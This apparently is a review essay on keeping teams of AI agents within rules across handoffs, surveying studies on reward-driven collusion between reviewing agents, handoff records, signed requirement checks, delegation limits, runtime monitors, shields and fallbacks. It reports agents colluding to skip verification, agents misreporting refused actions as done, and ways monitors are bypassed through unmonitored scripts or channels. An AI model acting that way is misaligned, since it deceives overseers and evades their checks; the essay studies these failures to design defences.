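Losing what the old agents knew could be useful if they had got used to breaking a rule. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that checked each other's code. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of the partner's tool calls. But the logs had at least 2,000 characters, and the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so they could follow the rule only by rejecting everything. The reward, however, favoured accepting good work.

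Many pairs of agents began to accept each other's work based on summaries. Cahyono calls this collusion. Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second episode of mutual acceptance, which gave 15 histories for each of three models, and then continued each history under different conditions.

In the replacement tests, one agent lost its memory, which amounted to putting a new agent in its place:

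| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward stopped** | | | |
| Work the remaining colluder accepted | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Work the newcomer accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward continued** | | | |
| Runs where collusion returned, one colluder kept | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Runs where collusion returned, both agents new | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

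Without the reward, replacing one agent ended the collusion, because it takes two agents to accept each other's work. But the remaining agent mostly kept breaking the rule by itself. With the reward, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs returned to collusion much more often if one colluder had stayed. New DeepSeek pairs colluded so readily that a remaining colluder couldn't make a difference within the five episodes.

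Most of the increase in joint acceptance comes from the colluder, and the newcomers didn't become much more permissive. In GPT-6-Luna pairs where both agents were new, each accepted 31% of the work. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept in about 10% of episodes (0.31 × 0.31), and the observed figure was 12%. For a colluder that accepted 75% and a newcomer that accepted 40%, the same calculation gives 30%, close to the observed 33%.

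Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model and the reward continued. Earlier research had found that pricing programs trained by simple trial and error stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to a particular partner. Cahyono's agents had instead learned that a summary was good enough, which they could apply to any partner.

Clearing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history. Removing only the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts usually did not end it. Of the nine combinations of model and removed part, only GPT-6-Luna without its past chat stopped colluding completely.

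The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Once agents could send complete logs, the agents that had colluded read them and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. A company whose agents ignore a rule should therefore check whether they can follow it before replacing them.

Cahyono studied only one game and selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, so other conventions may be easier to break. The newcomers also started with no history. In practice, successors usually inherit their predecessor's history, and Choi and colleagues' experiments on changing models during a task suggest they would take on some of the old habits too.

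### Learning a rule from other agents' reactions

Some rules never appear in a briefing because nobody has written them down. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether a newcomer could learn such rules from how other agents treated it. The newcomer, a small Gemma model, could discuss difficult exam questions with two established agents that followed an arbitrary norm, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the established agents answered only "No response."

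A memory of its last ten discussions wasn't enough for a newcomer to follow the group's norms, even with a frontier model. Newcomers did better when a separate component studied how the established agents wrote, then edited the newcomers' messages before they were sent. Results still varied widely with the model and the type of norm.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents harmless habits that the group didn't enforce. Newcomers copied these along with the real norm. In one case, the group required only a particular symbol, but the component inferred a rule that also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Components that compared accepted messages with refused ones made this mistake less often, but they still made it.

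Newcomers didn't become more selective about the habits they copied when copying had a drawback. The experimenters limited replies to 200 words and had some agents begin theirs with a sonnet. Task performance and compliance with the real norm then both fell by more than half among newcomers whose editing component used the best-performing model. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying them has a drawback.

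The norms were deliberately arbitrary, and a rule with an obvious purpose might be easier to infer. But the outgoing reviewer's habit of reading the annexes would be even harder to learn this way, because nobody on the document team reacts when a reviewer skips an annex. For rules that somebody does enforce, the simplest way to help a new agent is to tell it which rule a refused action broke, as AMELI's governors could do in an electronic institution.

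### Passing on four facts about each unmet requirement

Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs by adding four facts about the requirement, without restoring the rest of the original record. For file 18, the document team's version might be:

- **Status:** stop, do not send file 18.
- **Missing condition:** the reviewer's approval.
- **Who can resolve it:** the reviewer.
- **What to do meanwhile:** ask the reviewer for a decision.

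In the 64 handoffs described above, this raised the share of runs in which the next agent recognised the requirement from 6.2% to 99.2%. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%. They rose to 7.0% without the stop label, but stayed at 0% when any one of the other three facts was left out. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, the stop label alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while stating only the missing condition reduced them to 73.4%.

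The other facts are still useful, because an agent that knows only that it must stop can't tell how to resume. The method also relies on someone filling in the fields correctly. Sun and colleagues copied them from the source record, but an outgoing agent would have to write them from memory. For Rule 1, the harness could fill in the fields from its list of approvals, much as the replacement agents in Marsden and colleagues' settlement recovered their duties from the ledger.

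The colluders in Cahyono's paper could still read the verification rule when they broke it, so a clear record wouldn't have stopped them. A clear record also couldn't have included the rules that the writers in Liu's paper hadn't yet worked out.

### Turning requirements into checks that code can run

Ordinary code can also check the team's final decision, so that the team doesn't have to rely on the next agent to obey the handoff. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues had the first agent list each requirement as an exact quote from the user's request and a condition that a program can test. For Rule 1, the condition would be "if file 18 is sent, file 18 is approved". The code discards any quote that isn't in the request, signs the list, and later tests the final decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the team gets one chance to correct it. If it fails again, the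 code stops the task.

The experimenters compared this with a structured list of requirements that no code checked. In each of 48 artificial tasks, agents chose three settings under two requirements. In the attacked runs, a program altered one of the requirements on its way to the next agent. The results for the main model, Qwen3-8B, were:

| Handoff | Broke a requirement | Met every requirement | Stopped without a decision |
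|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | | | |
| Structured list, unchecked | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Signed list, checked | 14.6% | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| **Requirement altered in transit** | | | |
| Structured list, unchecked | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Unsigned list, checked | 79.2% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| Signed list, checked | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without an attack, the check stopped most tasks that would have ended in a bad decision, but it didn't increase the number of good decisions. Under attack, the unsigned list gave little protection because the code checked decisions against the altered requirement. The signature exposed every alteration, but the team then couldn't finish the task.

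Checking didn't help every model. With no attack, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 1 of 36 tasks when given the unchecked list and 4 of 36 when given the signed one, while gemma-4-12b did so in 3 and 6. These small differences could be due to chance, but they show no sign of a benefit for models that already handle structured lists well.

The weak point is the first agent's translation of the request into a list of requirements. Qwen3-8B's lists captured the most important requirement only about 81% of the time. No team committed a decision that broke a requirement when the experimenters supplied perfect lists. When they instead added one malicious line before the list was signed, the code enforced the altered list, and violations with gemma-4-12b rose from 16.7% to 97.2%.

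Such checks would solve the main problem in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because a note describing approval as a formality can't change the result of a test. In Cahyono's game, they would have prevented any work from being accepted, but the operators would have discovered on the first day that nobody could follow their rule.

### Authority that can only narrow

A different safeguard limits what the next agent is able to do, whatever its briefing says. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes each agent's authority as four sets: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it must not take (X). When one agent delegates work to another, the infrastructure combines the first agent's authority with the limits of the second agent's role:

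S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent delegates to another, the new agent gets only the permissions that both its own role and the delegating agent have, but it is bound by the prohibitions on either. Suppose the request handler may read the folders for requests 18 and 19, while the sender's role covers folder 18 and the payroll. If the handler delegates to the sender, the sender can read only folder 18. A ban on combining payroll access with outside email would apply to every later agent in the chain, even if nobody mentioned it in a briefing.

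Muruaga also gives each chain a budget for potential damage and proves that the resources an agent can reach never increase from one agent to the next. The proof requires each agent to start from the total that earlier agents have used. If the handler has used 0.6 of a budget of 1.0, the sender can have at most 0.4 left. If the sender's total restarted at zero, it could have more left than the agent that delegated to it, and the guarantee would fail.

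The software gave the expected answer in all 99 of Muruaga's test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight delegations. These scenarios check that the program follows its design. In separate tests on AgentDojo, turning the controls on lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

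This approach deals well with ownership deferral. In Muruaga's system, a high-impact action needs a single-use approval tied to that exact action, so an outgoing agent can't create permission by telling its successor to use its own judgement. The approach helps less with Cahyono's colluding agents, because they were authorised to accept work and the violation was in the evidence they relied on.

Delegation also differs from replacement. A new reviewer needs the full authority of the reviewer role, which the old reviewer may never have had if its assignment was narrow. The company should therefore issue that authority directly, because passing it through a series of agents with different roles could leave the last one unable to do anything.

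The system also loses its record of past actions when a session ends. If one agent reads the payroll and describes it in a handoff note, a successor in a new session could email that note to an outsider without triggering the ban on combining payroll access with outside email. To prevent this, the harness would have to pass the list of past actions to the successor along with the work.

### Writing each note from the full record

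For lessons that agents work out over time, Liu recommends keeping the complete record outside the agents' context and letting each agent consult it when writing a note for its successor. The note stays short, so agents need the extra context only while writing it. This removes the repeated compression that caused most of the loss in Liu's strongest models. It should also help with Sun and colleagues' multihop summaries, because each writer would see the original requirement, not just the latest description of it.

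Eight short games fit into a model's context window, but months of the document team's work wouldn't, and Liu didn't test records of that size. The writer would have to search a record that long, and it is hard to search for an observation whose importance nobody has recognised.

A complete record also preserves bad habits. The team's history might contain hundreds of files that the old reviewer approved without reading the annexes, and a writer could reasonably describe skipping them as the normal procedure. Leaving out the agents' private reasoning probably wouldn't prevent this, since Cahyono's pairs still colluded in 66% to 100% of episodes after their private reflections were deleted. The harness should therefore take the rules from the company's records and use the team's history only for lessons about the work.

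## What checks outside the model miss, and how they combine with proof

A check on outgoing email works the same way for every new sender, even if the previous sender's notes left something out. This is a reason to rely on enforcement alone, and Kaptein and colleagues come close to that view when they claim that a rule about earlier steps can only be enforced at runtime. The opposing view is that enforcement can't replace guarantees made beforehand, because somebody still has to establish that the enforcer works.

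Security engineers have long accepted that a program guarding access to a system should itself be checked beforehand. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) repeats James Anderson's criteria for such a program: it must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. *Agenra* (2026) meets the last criterion with a monitor whose core is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its developers proved properties of the core's functions before using them to check live tool calls.

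With enforcement, engineers can therefore prove how one short program behaves instead of how three unpredictable agents behave. But even a correct program enforces a rule only under certain conditions.

### Actions that go around the check

Suppose the document team's sender can also run short scripts to convert files. A script that uploads file 18 to a website never calls the email tool, so the check for Rule 1 never runs. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors attached to the tool interface cover only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor covers all input and output on the host machine, and the agent runs in isolation with no other channel.

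*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) lists seven assumptions behind its proofs, including that the model can reach tools only through the monitor. Untrusted text must also pass the monitor before it enters the model's context, and if an agent makes several calls at once, the monitor has to decide on them one at a time. A harness that checks and executes every call and fetch can meet these assumptions. They fail if the agent carries memories from one session to the next or uses an unmonitored browser, and a team of agents that works for months may well do both.

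Isolation can also fail. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI agents assumed to be isolated from one another were in contact during a July 2026 incident.

### Tools that do more, or less, than the call suggests

A check on the call send(18) examines only the call, so it can miss some of what the tool will do. The address might belong to a mailing list, or file 18 might contain a link to a folder of unapproved files. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for tool-using agents, warns that tool descriptions can be incomplete or out of date, and that a harness can't fully infer what every external tool does.

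*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from engineering design. An agent can save a drawing successfully without changing the dimension it was supposed to change. The official design can also change after the check but before the agent's result takes effect. In the document team, an employee could edit file 18 between the check and the email. To avoid sending the edited file, the email tool could make a fixed copy, compare its hash with that of the approved version, and send that copy only if the hashes match.

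In the researchers' tests, none of 29 hazardous changes took effect. They stress that this result shows whether the software handled a fixed set of cases as specified, not how likely it is to be safe. Even if the 29 cases had been a random sample, the true failure rate could have been almost 10%.

*Kairos* reduces the problem by holding an action's effects in a staging area and checking them just before they become final. If the monitor refuses a held effect, it must tell the agent. Otherwise, the agent might tell a customer that a file is on its way when the email was never sent.

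### Rules that a program can't test

*Agenra*'s monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up before the tool runs, but it doesn't check whether the reviewer's judgement was right. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes the same limit for signed approvals. If every protected action goes through the check, the check blocks all invalid proofs, but a compromised signer can still supply a false claim that satisfies the policy. An outsider who convinces the reviewer that file 18 is public can obtain a genuine approval, and the email then complies with Rule 1.

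### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Leaking a file requires both reading it and sending it to an outsider. Suppose the request handler can read confidential files but can't send email, while the sender can send email but can't open those files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can together if the handler can message the sender.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can combine their abilities to reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. These counterexamples are simple, but they rule out the common shortcut of approving each agent separately and assuming that the team is safe.

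The lists of forbidden combinations in Muruaga's system address this directly. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if, for each such outcome, the list contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The infrastructure must also admit actions one at a time, and the list must stay the same during a session. The hardest requirement is completeness, because engineers have to think of every forbidden outcome in advance.

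Some violations don't show up in any single run. Suppose customers may learn that the company refused their request, but not whether the reason was a secret investigation. The sender has two standard refusal letters and uses one of them only when there is an investigation. Each letter is harmless on its own, but a customer who compares them can learn about the investigation.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, express such rules as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

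if public(t) = public(t′) and allowed(t) = allowed(t′), then disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)

Here "public" is the non-secret input, "allowed" is the confidential information the reply may depend on, and "disclosed" is the relevant content of the reply. In the example, the only allowed information is that the company refused the request.

They prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of such a rule, however capable the monitor is. A run always agrees with itself, so every run satisfies the rule on its own, and the monitor can't flag any run without raising a false alarm.

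The company could block every letter once the sender has learned the reason for a refusal, but this would also block harmless letters. It could instead compare runs that differ only in the secret reason, but agents vary from run to run, so a finite number of comparisons gives only statistical evidence. A better solution is to have the letter written by an agent that never receives the reason. Engineers can establish this before launch by checking which information reaches that agent, which provides a guarantee that checking each run can't.

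Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models on a similar case. In two runs, a scheduling assistant offered different meeting times depending on why another slot was busy. When the models judged one action at a time, eight approved everything in all 30 trials. The ninth blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked one in one of 30 harmless trials. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time. When the models were given both runs together, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

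Other violations build up within a single run, where a suitable check can find them. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent based on Qwen3-30B shared more calendar information in total than the user had agreed to. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented it in every run and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. Gemma-4 never shared too much even without a guard, so a company that tested only Gemma-4 might not realise that it could need one after switching models.

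### Rules that have changed

An enforcer applies whichever rules it has loaded. Suppose the company decides on Monday that files with personal data need a second approval. Muruaga's theorem requires the list of forbidden combinations to stay fixed during a session, so a session that began on Friday would continue under the old list. The enforcer's set of approved files would also still contain files with only one approval.

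The engineers would have to end the open sessions and remove those files from the set. Li and colleagues' freshness check could catch an agent working from an old version of the rules, but it can't detect that the company forgot to enter the new one.

### What wrong refusals cost

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how coded checks affect an agent's work on the airline tasks from a customer-service benchmark. The tools in these tasks carry out any correctly formatted request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

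Four checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a larger repeat with new random seeds. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated.

The checks varied greatly in quality. This table covers the four checks and a fifth that they tried but left out of the main test. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed one check from the set of five:

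| Check | Calls blocked | Wrongly blocked | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 20 | +3 points |
| Baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic-economy rules | 18 | 3 | +6 points |
| Number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time. The passenger check was always right, yet agents completed more tasks without it, though that difference may be due to chance. A correct refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent will find another way to finish the task. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

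Reddy and colleagues used the same 50 tasks to write and test the checks, so new tasks might produce more wrong refusals. They also chose to allow a call whenever a check crashes. This avoids unnecessary interruptions, but the document team's engineers should block the call if the check for Rule 1 crashes, because nobody can take back an emailed file.

When a rule is hard to code, a second model can act as the check. In Xiao and colleagues' customer-service tests, a model judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the coded checks did, but agents completed far fewer permitted tasks with the judge. A judge also adds a model call for each action it examines. Reddy and colleagues' checks add no model calls, although Reddy and colleagues didn't measure how much delay the checks cause.

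### From reminder to gate

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested how much of the benefit comes from blocking actions and how much from giving the agent better information. Agents worked through projects, such as a ten-step purchase, while a simulated user asked for the steps out of order and changed the plan midway. Some requests were traps, such as asking again for a finished step without saying to redo it. An episode counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes.

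The rules, models and episodes stayed the same, but information about the state of the project reached the agent in four ways. The table shows the share of successful episodes in the ten-step projects:

| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Plus an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instead, an instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
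| The same instruction plus a gate that refuses invalid actions | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B often repeated finished steps even though the checklist marked them as done. It did better with a status list it kept itself (70%), although nobody checked the list. Instructions helped more, but only when the model followed them. The gate could block some errors whether or not the model followed instructions.

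The gate's advantage over instructions is less certain for Qwen3-235B. The main scoring counted a step as carried out if the agent mentioned the step's completion code, even in a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting such mentions, the difference between the gate and instructions was no longer statistically significant for that model.

The gate had its own failures. In ten sets of episodes with Qwen3-235B, agents missed 68 required steps, and the gate's record wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked. With Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's replies to the user made 70 of 86 refused actions look completed. Notifying the agent of each refusal in the same turn eliminated this problem.

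The gate also depended on a language model to match each request to a step. When another model reworded the requests, the matching remained about 98% accurate, but success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. A few wrong matches caused many failures because the agent followed the resulting instructions.

On a different benchmark, PM-Bench, agents had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded 63% of the time with the conversation only, 72% with a checklist and 55% with a gate that enforced the judgement of another model call. That gate refused about 22 choices per run, of which about 17 were correct. The document team should therefore use a gate to check conditions such as "this file has an approval" and a reminder for ones such as "this explanation might upset the customer".

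### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

A log can show which agent took each action and which checks passed, but the company may also want to decide who was responsible for a leak. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that this can be impossible under certain assumptions. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares among the humans and AI agents involved, with four requirements:

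- An agent has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- An agent's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew.
- At least one agent has a share above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when humans and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, the handler might pass work to the reviewer, which reports to a human supervisor, who instructs the handler. Each AI agent gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest product of these two scores among the AI agents in the loop.

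Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend on the whole loop, and that nobody in it can foresee them with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares in a loop of c members then add up to at most c(1 − Λ). This is less than 1, so the requirements contradict each other, whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/c

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each share can be at most 0.3, so at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

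The proof makes three main assumptions: that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a policy that follows human wishes and an autonomous one, that an agent has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if it can affect it, and that influences around the loop settle into a single stable state. The pattern of who influences whom must also stay fixed.

Tibebu and Shemtaga show that the first assumption can hold approximately, but the others fit long-running teams poorly. Agents join and leave, and small errors can grow as they pass from one agent to another. Their tests on 3,000 synthetic systems confirm that the calculations are consistent with the theorem, but nobody knows whether any deployed system exceeds the threshold.

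The requirement about foresight is also questionable. Suppose one employee knowingly takes a 1% risk of leaking a file, and the file leaks. That employee's share can be at most 0.01, which leaves 99% of the responsibility unassigned, even though there is no AI agent and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that responsibility can always be fully assigned below the threshold, but this assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which isn't true here. Courts can also hold several people each liable for the whole of a shared harm.

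The theorem is therefore weak evidence that real companies can't assign responsibility. Before anything goes wrong, a company can name a person to answer for each role, although this gives up the requirement that responsibility never exceed foresight. Enforcement can also lower Λ, because it limits what agents can do without approval.

### Shields computed beforehand

Engineers can also combine proof with enforcement. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods for agents that learn by trial and error. One of them is a shield, an enforcer that engineers compute from a safety property and a model of the environment. The computation treats the environment as an opponent and finds every action after which the agent can still avoid ever violating the property. During the run, the shield either offers the agent only those actions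 or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

Suppose the document team must answer each accepted request within two working days, and the reviewer can handle at least four files a day. A check that triggers only after a missed deadline is too late to prevent it. A shield would let the handler accept requests until eight were open, then block a ninth, because the team could not be sure of answering it in time. The guarantee holds only while the reviewer handles at least four files a day.

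When safety is uncertain, a probabilistic shield blocks any action for which the probability of staying safe is below a threshold. For a team of agents, engineers can compute one shield for all joint actions or several shields that each cover part of the team. To interfere as little as possible, the shield should change the actions of as few agents as it can.

The computation has to cover every reachable state, which is impractical for large systems. One alternative is to analyse only the next few steps while the system runs. This has no guaranteed limit on computing time, so it suits agents that can safely wait for an answer, which is usually true of an agent sending an email but often not of a moving robot.

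### Switching to a trusted fallback

Control engineers use a related design called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simpler, verified controller in reserve. A switch hands control to the simpler controller while it can still keep the system safe. The engineers don't need to prove anything about the complex controller, but they must prove that the switch acts early enough and that the simpler controller works from every state in which it might take over.

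For Rule 1, the document team's fallback could send nothing and pass all requests to an employee. If Rule 2 has a deadline, doing nothing would eventually break it, so the fallback has to send the standard letter.

Some tasks have no safe fallback once they are under way. Suppose an agent moves records by deleting each one from the old archive before writing it to the new one. If the enforcer stops the agent between those two steps, the record is lost. The engineers could reverse the order, or combine the steps into one operation that either completes or has no effect. When no such redesign is possible, the check has to come before the agent starts the task.

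### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A monitor can also test whether a proof's assumptions still hold. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer in which a learning agent may choose only actions that a verified strategy allows. If a monitor detects that the environment has stopped behaving as the proof assumed, it lifts the restriction, since the proof no longer shows that those actions are safe. The agent may then choose unsafe actions, so a company would probably prefer to switch to a fallback.

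The document team's engineers could monitor several assumptions in this way. They could count the files the reviewer handles each day, verify who wrote each entry in the approval log, and compare the mail server's record of outgoing messages with the email tool's record. A message that appears only in the server's record would have bypassed the check, but the engineers would find it only after it had been sent.

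Other assumptions are harder to monitor. The proof of Rule 2 without a deadline assumed that an agent able to act will eventually do so. This is itself a liveness property, so no finite log can refute it. Another assumption is that "approved" means the reviewer read the annexes, and the log may contain no evidence of whether they did. Model updates can also invalidate monitors calibrated on an older model's behaviour.

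### What each method can secure

The table compares the three methods for different types of rule:

| Type of rule | Proof beforehand | Enforcement during the run | Agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single forbidden action**, such as emailing the payroll | Secures it if the harness provides no way to do it | Secures it if every route passes the check | Reduces attempts but gives no guarantee |
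| **Order of actions**, such as approval before sending | Secures it for a fixed workflow or a verified harness | Secures it if the records are accurate | Can fail after compaction or a handoff |
| **Deadline**, such as an explanation within two days | Secures it under assumptions about speed or an automatic fallback | Secures it if the enforcer can act by itself | Makes the explanation useful |
| **Eventual duty**, such as an explanation at some point | Secures it only if agents keep acting | Can issue reminders, but secures it only in special cases | Usually determines whether it happens |
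| **Information flow across agents** | Secures it by keeping the secret from whoever writes the reply | Blocks recorded flows, with some wrong refusals, but can miss differences between runs | Unreliable for single actions, better when comparing runs |
| **Matter of judgement**, such as avoiding embarrassment | Can show that a review step exists | Can require a review but not a good one | Has to make the decision, with no guarantee |
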